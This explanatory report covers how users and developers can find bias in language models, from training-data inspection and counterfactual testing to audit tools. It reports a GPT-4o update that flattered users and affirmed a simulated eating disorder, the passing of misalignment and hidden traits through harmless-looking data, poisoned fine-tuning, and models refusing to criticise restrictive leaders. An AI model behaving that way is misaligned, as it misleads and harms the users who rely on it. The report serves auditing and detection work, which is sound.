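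In some jobs, the user has no practical way to check the model's decisions. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* explains that care services in the United States and Britain use language models to summarize case notes. A person's records can span decades, and care workers don't have time to read them all. They have already caused avoidable harm because they didn't know of important details in the records. If a model described the same needs as less serious in women than in men, a care worker who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect it, and might arrange too little help for a woman. This is a prediction based on how people use the summaries, not a record of patients who went without care.

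### Biases that reached the public

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

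Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests and user trials were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

Users then complained that the model was too eager to please. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and started restoring the earlier model the next day.

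Users' approval was a poor test for this bias because the bias was to say what users liked to hear. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant can't tell from that conversation whether the model praises every plan. The incident shows that a harmful tendency reached the public, but it is weaker evidence that the tendency hurt anyone. The person who asked about hunger was testing the model, and OpenAI's account describes risks to mental health but no actual cases.

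In another case, a user noticed the bias because ChatGPT got his own surname wrong. Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in his application for a sociology fellowship in Bengaluru. It also gave him the surname "Sharma", which Indians associate with privileged castes. Singha's real surname signals that he is a Dalit, a member of the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy. The application didn't mention his surname, and ChatGPT had apparently guessed "Sharma" from an "s" in his email address. This happened in ordinary use, but one case can't show how common such errors are.

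Caste bias is harder to notice when the answer contains no obvious mistake. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini was asked about a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble. Gemini described her as a Dalit who had founded a sustainable packaging company and created opportunities for marginalised women. When the testers changed the surname to Sharma, Gemini described a technology founder with venture capital, a place on several "30 Under 30" lists and state governments as partners. Both portraits are flattering, so a reader who saw only one would have nothing to object to. One pair of answers only illustrates the bias, though, because Gemini might write a different story the next time.

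Users can also mistake a political slant for general caution. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study which found that major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A user who asks about one such leader and gets a refusal would have to make the same request about leaders of freer countries to see a slant.

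Developers can search real conversations for problems that their tests missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model uses people's responses to an answer to detect and diagnose faults in it. The method suits faults that annoy or surprise people, but it is less likely to catch a bias like the one in the writing experiments, where most users thought the suggestions were balanced and so had no reason to complain.

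The longer a bias goes unnoticed, the more likely it is to spread to later models, because developers reuse one model's answers as training examples for another. OpenAI describes this loop in its account of the goblins, where answers that mentioned the creatures went into the fine-tuning data and strengthened the habit. Goblins are harmless, but a bias against a group of people could spread the same way. OpenAI eventually removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it could filter them only once it knew which words to look for.

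## Can people find the bias in the training data or the prompt?

The owner of a fine-tuned model usually has the training examples and could check them for bias before training. This works only if the owner notices a skew in the examples and realises that a model will learn it.

### A skew in plain sight

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces, along with photographs from its supposed training data. The system was not a language model, but it had the same kind of problem as the office's letters, where tone was correlated with urgency.

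Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. In the first, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. The second left out a racial group, for example by using only white faces for both emotions. Most participants in these two were white. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people and used five sets of photographs: happy white and unhappy Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

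The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people reported no bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. This is a reason to show a dataset to the people it portrays as well as to its owner.

People perceived bias when they saw the system make biased decisions, such as reading white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. They then judged the system by those decisions and ignored the training data. Still, Rogers reports in *PSU study* that, according to Sundar, many people dismissed the errors as a one-time failure. Sundar attributes this to a belief that machines are neutral. He also thinks participants missed the skew in the training data because they were checking whether each face looked happy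 or sad rather than thinking about race.

Some participants may have seen the pattern but not expected the system to learn it, and their answers to the question about equal treatment don't rule this out. These participants would need an explanation of how training works, whereas people who missed the pattern would need someone to point it out.

Showing people the training data may even give them false confidence in the system. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* describes an earlier experiment in which 430 people saw training photographs whose labels were either accurate or wrong half the time. Accurate labels made people trust the system more. But a dataset can be labeled correctly and still be biased, for example if every smiling person in it is white. Some participants also saw the system classify every white person correctly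 and every Black person wrongly. People who perceived this bias trusted the system less, but they were no less keen to use it.

A skew in text is probably harder to notice than one in photos of faces, because people can see a face's apparent race at a glance but have to read hundreds of letters to learn that the urgent ones are formal. An owner, though, has more time than these participants did, knows the subject and has a reason to look. The experiments are good evidence that people don't spot a skew unprompted, but much weaker evidence of what a careful search would find.

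### Comparing texts by their features

An owner who suspects that tone matters can sort the letters by tone and count. The harder problem is to find a pattern that nobody suspects. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by checking each text for tens of thousands of features at once. Their method compares two sets of texts in five steps:

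1. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every text, and the software records its activations at one layer. The reader doesn't have to be the model that the owner plans to train, because the aim is to describe the texts.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers, a = σ(Wx + b), from which it can approximately rebuild x. Its training favours lists in which most numbers are zero. As a result, each position in the list, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.
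3. A language model writes a label for each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.
4. The software notes which features are active anywhere in each text.
5. For each feature, it subtracts the share of texts containing it in one set from the share in the other, and puts the largest differences at the top.

Suppose the office compared its urgent letters with the rest. A feature for formal language would be active in 90% of the urgent letters and 10% of the others. The difference of 80 percentage points would put it near the top of the list, even if nobody had thought to check tone.

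Jiang and colleagues tested the method on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some labels described the difference only indirectly, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content", a top feature for answers in an organised tone. A reader would have to look at the texts behind that label to understand the difference.

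The same features can reveal which things occur together within a single dataset. For this, the researchers used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i and j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i and j)

Here p is the share of texts that contain a feature. The score is 0 if two features are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. In the office's 1,000 letters, half are formal, half are urgent and 45% are both, so the score is log(0.45/0.25) / −log(0.45), or about 0.74. Many high scores are uninteresting because the features naturally go together, as "dog" and "pet" do. The software therefore keeps only pairs whose labels have little in common.

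To test their method, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with an odd combination of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method found the planted combinations. A language model asked to look for correlations found them only sometimes, and its answer could change when the researchers shuffled the texts.

The researchers then found a real case in the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of 10,000 examples, mathematical questions and lists were associated with the word "hope" in the answers. The researchers read those examples and found many answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3's developers had included this wording in the formatting instructions for the model that wrote the answers.

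Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new questions and found that it had learned the habit, especially for questions with several parts and a character in them. Some coding questions of this kind also triggered the sentence, so the habit had spread beyond mathematics. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B never used the sentence. The habit is harmless, but the case shows that searching the data can lead to a specific, testable prediction about the model.

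A person still has to go through the top pairs, read the texts and decide which pairs matter. A doctor or lawyer could do that part, but running the software takes programming skills, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the method with lay people. The method can find only features that the autoencoder has learned. Goodfire, the company that supplied the autoencoder, had removed a significant portion of the harmful features, which could hide some of the material that matters most in a search for social bias.

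### Flagging biased wording

UnBias-Plus is much easier to use. The Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian research institute, launched it in June 2026 as a free tool for newsrooms, personnel departments, health services and AI developers. Anyone can paste up to 750 words of English into a web page. The tool highlights phrases it classifies as biased, rates their severity, explains each choice and suggests a replacement. It also rewrites the whole text; for example, it might change "noncompliant patient refused medication" to "patient declined medication". The institute recommends using it to check training data and prompts as well as a model's answers.

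According to the Vector Institute's *FAQ*, the tool looks for emotionally loaded words, language that dehumanises groups, sweeping generalisations, slanted framing, euphemisms, provocative political labels and sensationalism. It works best on journalism, because its makers fine-tuned it mainly on English news articles.

In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from a set of news texts that they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini scored how much bias remained after rewriting and how well the tool handled the unbiased samples. On the second measure, a 5 means the tool left an unbiased text alone, and a 2 means it labelled the text as biased.

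| | Larger version (8B) | Smaller version (4B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias removed from biased texts | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Biased words flagged | 71% | 85% |
| Median score on unbiased texts | 5 | 2 |
| Fabricated content in flagged passages | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The smaller version catches more biased words but raises many more false alarms. On the Vector Institute's leaderboard, which tests ten versions of the tool on 300 samples, a median score of 2 means that a version mislabels more than half of the unbiased articles. Six of the ten versions have this score. If an owner used one of them on 1,000 training texts, 100 of them biased, it could raise more than 450 false alarms, and an owner who accepted every rewrite would change hundreds of texts unnecessarily.

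The evaluation used a language model as its judge, so it doesn't show whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. It also doesn't test whether a model trained on the rewritten texts is less biased. Rewriting would be counterproductive for some tasks, such as training a model to recognise abusive comments, because the model needs abusive comments to learn from.

Checking individual phrases also can't detect a pattern that exists only across many texts, such as the formal tone of the office's urgent letters or a habit of calling every professor "he". Comparing features across the whole set works better for these cases, though UnBias-Plus is the better choice for a slur or loaded word that appears only once.

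### Coaching people as they write prompts

A prompt is usually short enough to read in full, and people can find some skews in it without a special tool, for example by counting how many worked examples end in "Yes". It is harder for people to notice assumptions in their own wording. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, built a tool that comments on the user's wording before an image generator uses it.

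Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of beautiful girls in a forest. The tool warns that the prompt reinforces the idea that female beauty is mainly physical and risks objectifying the characters, then suggests "enchanting individuals in a forest". This removes the assumption about beauty but also the request for girls, so the user has to decide whether the new prompt still describes the picture they want.

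Researchers randomly assigned 344 people to receive inclusive coaching, coaching on how to write more detailed prompts, or no coaching. Everyone then asked for an image of a character of their choice and answered questions about the experience. People who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than people who received no coaching. They were also more confident than the other two groups that they could write effective prompts.

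The coaching made people think more about their prompts, which in turn increased their trust in the system. It also made them feel more able to match their trust to how trustworthy the system was. But the image generator was no more reliable than before, so the extra trust is not clearly a benefit. All these results are self-reported, so they don't establish that coached users could recognise a biased image or that their trust had become more accurate.

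Both kinds of coaching frustrated users more than no coaching did, and people found the inclusive version less helpful. Some resented feeling scolded, and the tool even flagged a request for "a cute toad". Others complained that it warned them about bias and then produced biased images anyway. Careful prompt wording may not prevent this when the bias is in the model's weights. Chen suggests making the warnings fit the prompt better, and Sundar suggests letting users turn them off.

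### Data that looks harmless

Even a careful search of the data can miss a bias, because the examples may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as biased. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing everything except properly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" on the sequences. The student started as the same model but never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

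Harmful behaviour can spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. The effect also occurred when the student was trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

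A mathematical argument explains how this is possible. If the teacher's weights change by a small amount Δ, its outputs on any text change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output. In the simplest case, training the student to copy those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|². A square can't be negative, so whatever the text is about, the student's weights move towards the teacher's or, in rare cases, at right angles to the teacher's change.

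This argument applies only if the two models start from the same weights, and the experimental results are largely consistent with that condition. The preference passed between models with the same or a closely matched base, but generally not between models with different bases. Putting the number sequences into a prompt did not pass on the preference, so this particular risk applies to fine-tuning.

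Ordinary sentences can also pass a bias from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a dolphin-loving teacher model paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was still 18.1 points when every sentence insulted dolphins, although a person reading those sentences would probably expect the student to like dolphins less. The effect was weaker for most of the other animals and not statistically significant for owls.

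Tools like UnBias-Plus clean data by using a language model to rewrite text. These findings suggest that the rewritten text might also pass that model's traits to the one the owner is training, if both share a base model. Gisler and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 nano and only preferences for animals, so the size of this risk is unknown.

How often subliminal learning happens in practice is also uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models it depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how many simple components the adapter can combine. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in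 only 12.9% when given none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to spread a bias, but it still matters to non-experts, who often fine-tune with adapters. An owner could also test a model without its usual system prompt, find no bias, and then use the model with that prompt.

Inspections can also miss bias for reasons other than hidden signals. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how training a model on a deliberately chosen, narrow stance can give it a broader ideology that its owner did not choose. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that examples with little effect in one training set can create hidden harmful behaviour in another.

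Inspection is still useful because it can find loaded words, missing groups and habits like Tulu-3's. But finding nothing rules out only the problems that inspection can detect. Cloud and colleagues recommend also checking where the data came from. If a language model wrote the examples, the owner can test that model for unwanted traits, especially if it shares a base with the model being trained. People who download a dataset may not know which model wrote it, in which case they have to test their own model after fine-tuning.

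## How can one person test a model for bias without writing code?

Anyone who can chat with a model can test it by running the same prompt with one detail changed, such as a name, and comparing the answers. This counterfactual test needs no access to the training data or the weights, and it can catch a bias that inspecting the training data missed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to studies of human discrimination. In a well-known 2004 field experiment, economists compared how employers responded to applicants named Emily or Greg with how they responded to applicants named Lakisha or Jamal.

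### The counterfactual test

Suppose a water company wants a chatbot to advise its staff on requests for more time to pay a bill. An employee could test it for racial bias as follows:

1. Choose a task that the model will really do, and ask for an answer that is easy to count. Here the prompt contains a customer's letter and asks whether to grant the extension, yes or no.
2. Copy the prompt and change one detail. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes the race that the name suggests. Replacing "Greg" with "Lakisha" would change the gender as well, so the employee couldn't tell which of the two mattered.
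3. Run each version many times. Start a new chat each time and turn off any memory feature, because earlier messages and stored facts about the user become part of the prompt.
4. Count the favourable answers to each version and compare them.

This test requires only copying, pasting and a spreadsheet, though 200 chats may take an afternoon. It also works for biases unrelated to social groups. The office that sorts letters could rewrite a formal letter in an informal tone, keep its content, and see whether the model still labels it urgent. But one tester will think of only some of the details worth changing, so it helps to involve other people, for example through crowd audits on platforms such as WeAudit.

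### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the model says yes in 65 of 100 runs for Greg and 50 of 100 for Jamal, a gap of 15 percentage points. Because the model draws its answers at random, some gap would probably appear even if it treated both names alike. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary if the employee repeated the whole test:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.65 × 0.35)/100 + (0.50 × 0.50)/100] ≈ 0.069

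Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favourable answers, and n is the number of runs for each name. The gap of 0.15 is about 2.2 standard errors. If the model treated the names alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 3% of such tests. By convention, a difference of about two standard errors or more is worth taking seriously.

With 20 runs for each name, the same shares would be 13 and 10 favourable answers. The gap is still 15 points, but the standard error is now 15.5 points, about as large as the gap itself. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about a third of tests, so the employee can't conclude that the model is biased or that it is fair.

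A single pair of chats is even weaker evidence. The two answers will differ half the time whether the model's true rates are 65% for Greg and 50% for Jamal or 50% for both. In the first case, about one pair in six will wrongly suggest that the model favours Jamal.

Detecting a small bias takes far more runs. A gap of five percentage points, such as 55% against 50%, takes about 800 runs per name to reach two standard errors. Someone who tests by hand and finds no bias has therefore ruled out only large ones.

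Repetition also can't show that a result holds for other names. A hundred runs with "Jamal" measure only the model's response to that name, which may be influenced by a celebrity who shares it. It is better to spread the runs over several names per group. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender.

The employee should also decide what to compare before starting. Someone who tests 20 details that make no difference has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass the threshold of two standard errors. If one detail out of many stands out, the employee should test it again with new runs.

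### Which detail to change

A name is only one way a model can learn about a person. Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation with someone from that group, and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". Their 14.8 million prompts asked for advice on health, salaries or the law. Race should have made no difference to the answers, for example when a user asked whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss.

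Names and earlier conversations usually led to little average difference between the answers Black and White users received, while dialect and plain statements of race often led to a larger one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on how race was signalled, with some signals leading to more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users. An employee who swapped names and found no difference could therefore miss a bias against people who write in a dialect.

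The researchers also measured how each signal changed the answers compared with a prompt that had no signal. The changes were almost the same for Black and White users given the same kind of signal, with an average correlation of 0.98. For users of the same race given different kinds of signal, the correlation was only 0.66. Adding a name can therefore change an answer, whatever race the name suggests. A tester should compare Jamal with Greg, because comparing Jamal with a letter that has no name would mix the effect of race with the effect of including a name.

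*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of signal and found stronger bias from highly explicit ones. Explicit statements may therefore make a bias easier to detect, but few customers state their race in a letter about a water bill.

In June 2026, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues in Chile proposed a way to make such tests more realistic. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* points out that most tests measure how a model judges somebody else, as in the water company's case. A model could pass all of them and still give worse advice to some of its own users. For instance, it might suggest assertive tactics to one person negotiating a salary and timid ones to another. Their method, situated interaction auditing, keeps the request the same and varies what the model can infer about the person asking from a name, a writing style or a stated identity.

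The tester should use signals that real users give, and try them in combination as well as separately. The test should run over several turns where possible, because a small difference may grow during a conversation. The tester should also choose several measures in advance, such as tone, detail and usefulness, because unequal advice is seldom a simple matter of yes or no.

Abeliuk and colleagues tried part of this with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. They asked three models for advice in nine areas of life, starting each prompt with the Spanish for "My name is". Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names. The effect size was 0.48, so the average difference was about half the typical spread between answers. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open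 model, wrote more positively to users with low-status names, with an effect size of −0.37. The newer Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone.

These results are tentative leads, because the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for all of them together. They hid the names from the other language models that scored how useful and technical the answers were. A person working alone can do the same by removing the names, shuffling the answers and asking a colleague to rate them.

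### Tools that supply the test sentences

EDIA, a tool that Alonso Alemany and colleagues built for experts in discrimination, reads the model's probabilities directly, so users don't need to repeat runs. They type a sentence with a blank and a list of words that could fill it, and the tool shows the model's probability for each version. For example, a user could compare "boy" and "girl" in a sentence about who is good at mathematics. If the probabilities are uneven, the user can adjust the words until the sentence expresses the stereotype they have in mind, then try the same sentence on another model.

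The person testing the model needs to know the language and the culture. When the researchers measured 16 words in English, eight were closer to feminine words than to masculine ones, but only five were when the words were translated into Spanish. One reason is that the translation changed the test by turning "nurse" into "enfermero", which is grammatically masculine.

The team held four workshops with experts in discrimination, of whom there were 100 or 150 (the paper gives both figures). Participants explored prejudice about age, weight, disability, poverty and people's home province within Argentina, though most specialised in gender. One group found that a model associated words for female sexuality with disease and words for male sexuality with health. This is good evidence that people without technical training can use EDIA to find biases, including some that a programmer might not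 think of. The team did not measure how often the participants' conclusions were right.

*BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that lets an expert test a model for a particular stereotype without writing hundreds of sentences by hand. The user names two groups and two sets of traits, and ChatGPT writes sentences that combine them, then rewrites each sentence with the other group. The tool reports how often the tested model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. A model with no lean would score 50%.

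Eight people from medicine, social science, psychology and the liberal arts tried the tool, most with little or no technical knowledge of language models. They took about 40 minutes to run a ready-made test and then one of their own. They gave the tool 74.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the average is 68, but with so few people the difference could be chance. Afterwards, they said they were more aware of bias in AI.

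Some participants weren't sure whether a perfectly fair model would score 0% or 50%. The answer is 50%, so someone who expected 0% would think a fair model was badly biased. Reading individual sentences helped more than the score did. One participant noticed that a sentence calling a Black person "articulate" was biased in a way the test hadn't intended. Others were uncomfortable typing stereotypes, especially about groups they didn't belong to.

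Both tools require the user to name a bias. AdaTest++ offers more help to someone with only a vague suspicion. A language model proposes test sentences, and the person marks each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure", sorts the results into folders, and asks in ordinary words for more tests of a certain kind. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms and turned their strategies into ready-made requests. One is for sentences that follow a fixed pattern, such as praise for an employee followed by a mild criticism.

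Six employees of a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Five of them had worked professionally with machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about non-experts. Three tested a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and found, for example, that it labelled being born into a wealthy family as positive and into a poor one as negative. The other three tested a question-answering bot. On average, participants found 0.83 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 for an earlier version on simpler tasks.

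The variety of the results is more impressive than the speed. The six people created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. But the tally depends on what each person counted as a failure. It includes an answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which many people wouldn't consider a failure. AdaTest++ is therefore best for collecting suspicions, which the user can then check with a counterfactual test.

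The models in these three studies are outdated. EDIA's examples used Spanish word lists with numerical codes and BETO, a Spanish model from 2020 that fills in blanks and can't hold a conversation. BiasTestGPT tested BERT, GPT-2 and early versions of Llama and Falcon, while AdaTest++ tested GPT-3 and Microsoft's Azure sentiment program. The biases people found aren't evidence about current chatbots, but people probably still have the same difficulties reading a score. Most chat services don't show the probabilities that EDIA and BiasTestGPT rely on, so users have to estimate them by repeating the prompt.

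### Tools that display the difference

The Dialectal Bias Analyser, which Ghimire (2025) presents in *How AI Fails*, shows how differences in toxicity scores can lead a website to treat comments differently. The user types a sentence, and toxic-bert, a program for moderating online comments, scores its toxicity from 0 to 1. The user then moves a slider to set the score above which a website would flag the comment.

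Toxic-bert gives a score of 0.68 to a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a Muslim man. With the slider at 0.70, only the sentence about the Muslim man counts as toxic. At 0.50 both do, and at 0.95 neither does. Someone who looked only at the verdicts could miss the bias at many settings, which is a reason to record the score too whenever a model gives one. One pair is enough to establish the difference for that sentence, because toxic-bert gives the same text the same score every time.

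Ghimire also ran 20,000 tweets through the program. Those in African American English scored nearly twice as high for toxicity, on average, as those in standard American English. The two sets of tweets said different things, so this isn't a counterfactual test. Ghimire also assumed that all the tweets were harmless. Ghimire expects the slider to give users an "Aha!" moment but reports no study of whether it does.

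Chatbot answers vary randomly, so TreeTracer, the software described in *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), combines hundreds of them into one diagram. The user picks a word in a prompt and two lists of replacements, such as men's and women's names. In the paper's case studies, the software used 15 words from each list and collected 15 answers for each word, or 225 per list. It draws each list's answers as a tree that splits wherever they differ, with thicker branches for more probable words. The user can view the two trees side by side or merge them.

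A word may be missing from one tree only because the software never drew it, so in the merged view TreeTracer gets the word's probability from the model in both contexts. Suppose "she" has an average probability of 0.70 in sentences about nurses and receptionists, and 0.10 in sentences about doctors and mechanics. The tool divides 0.70 by the sum of the two, 0.80, and reports that 87.5% of the preference lies with the first group.

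The researchers asked an open model, Apertus-8B, what a new graduate wants to become. "Lawyer" was almost evenly split, with 51.3% of the preference for men's names, while "doctor" leaned towards men at 59.3% and "teacher" towards women at 60.2%. These percentages don't show how likely the model is to use a word. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same split as 0.4 and 0.2, so a striking percentage may be for a word that users will rarely see.

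Pelossi and colleagues designed TreeTracer for researchers, prompt engineers and advanced users. They tested it with seven computer science students with a background in machine learning, who gave it 76.9 on the same usability questionnaire. The students found the diagrams easy to follow but disagreed about whether they would need technical support. Nobody has shown that a doctor or a lawyer could read the diagrams correctly. Whether such displays make people too confident is a separate question.

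### Do the test sentences measure bias or grammar?

Many published tests of bias use fixed templates, such as a group followed by "is" and a trait. Pelossi and colleagues argue that these templates can reveal a model's grammatical habits instead of its associations. Shaib and colleagues trained models that kept giving the usual answer to a familiar sentence pattern even when key words had changed, which shows how this could happen.

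In a counterfactual test, both versions have the same form and only the group differs, so the form alone can't create a gap between them, but it can make the gap larger or smaller. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the same biases in ten models with templates, which averaged 3.5 words, and with sentences generated by ChatGPT, which averaged 16. The generated sentences gave slightly higher estimates of bias overall. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.39 across biases and 0.45 across models, so the choice of sentences affected which bias and which model looked worst.

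A practical test uses many wordings. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) automate this for personnel departments and ethics committees that have to test a model in languages their staff may not speak well. They start from a library of over 300 prompts and templates in each of three languages. Their software has a language model translate and reword each template before filling in the groups, so every group still gets identical wording.

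Rewording can spoil a test, so a person has to read the results. In early trials, one paraphrase would have produced the question "Is a men better than a women?" When Kocielnik and colleagues checked 1,500 of ChatGPT's sentences, 6.9% used a word in the wrong sense, such as "drama" for something other than the art form, and in 5% the group had no real connection with the trait. The water company's employee could ask a chatbot for ten versions of the customer's letter, discard the bad ones and divide the runs among the rest.

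### Separate or side-by-side answers

Putting both versions into one prompt and asking the model to compare them can change the result, as Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. Three models rated each tweet, either by itself or next to its partner, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness.

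Even with separate ratings, the models judged the standard versions more favourably on nearly every trait. The difference generally grew when the models rated the two versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, the effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in further increased the side-by-side bias for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The increase isn't universal, since other versions of Llama showed weaker side-by-side effects than the one in the main experiment.

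A result that changes with the test's format can still be informative, because rating one text and comparing two are different tasks, and a model may be more biased in one of them. The tester should use the format that people will use in practice. An employer who has a model rank CVs should put several in one prompt and run the test in both orders, since models may also favour a position in a list. The water company deals with one letter at a time, so its employee should keep the chats separate.

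An average can also hide unequal treatment. If a model rates the dialect version one point higher in half of the pairs and one point lower in the other half, the average difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction. Random variation pushes this measure above zero even in a fair model, so anyone using it should first have the model score identical texts twice to see how much the scores vary.

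The format also matters when testing a model after its owner has tried to fix the bias. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated the versions separately, the fine-tuning reduced the effect size for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for the other eight.

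## What do groups of ordinary users find that others miss?

Someone who tests a model alone can check only the biases they think of. A group will suspect more biases, some because of experiences the developer's testers have never had. Shen and colleagues describe "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people notice a system's harmful behaviour while using it, then investigate it and try to make sense of it. They argue that people can do this without knowing how the system works. Users can also catch harms that appear only in particular social settings or when people use a system in ways its makers didn't expect.

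### Audits that start by accident

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that it showed only him. He flipped the picture to check whether position mattered, and got the same result. Another user made a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that his red tie might be the reason, but the preview still showed McConnell after the ties were swapped. Each of these counterfactual tests, run by strangers, ruled out another explanation. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it, but after the complaints it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

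Public attention is a poor guide to whether a bias exists, though. Shen and colleagues describe how small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into 2.5 out of 10. That distortion was real but got little publicity. Yelp's critics risked losing their livelihoods and had a forum where they could organise, while Booking.com's users could reach each other only through hotel reviews.

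Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so the cases show that users can uncover biases, but we can't tell from them how many biases users miss. None of the 15 involved a chatbot.

### A platform for shared audits

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to make such audits depend less on luck. Its workflow has two linked loops. In the first, users try prompts, inspect the results, consider how they relate to their own lives and report anything harmful. In the second, people discuss the reports and check whether others understand the harm, which may suggest new prompts to try.

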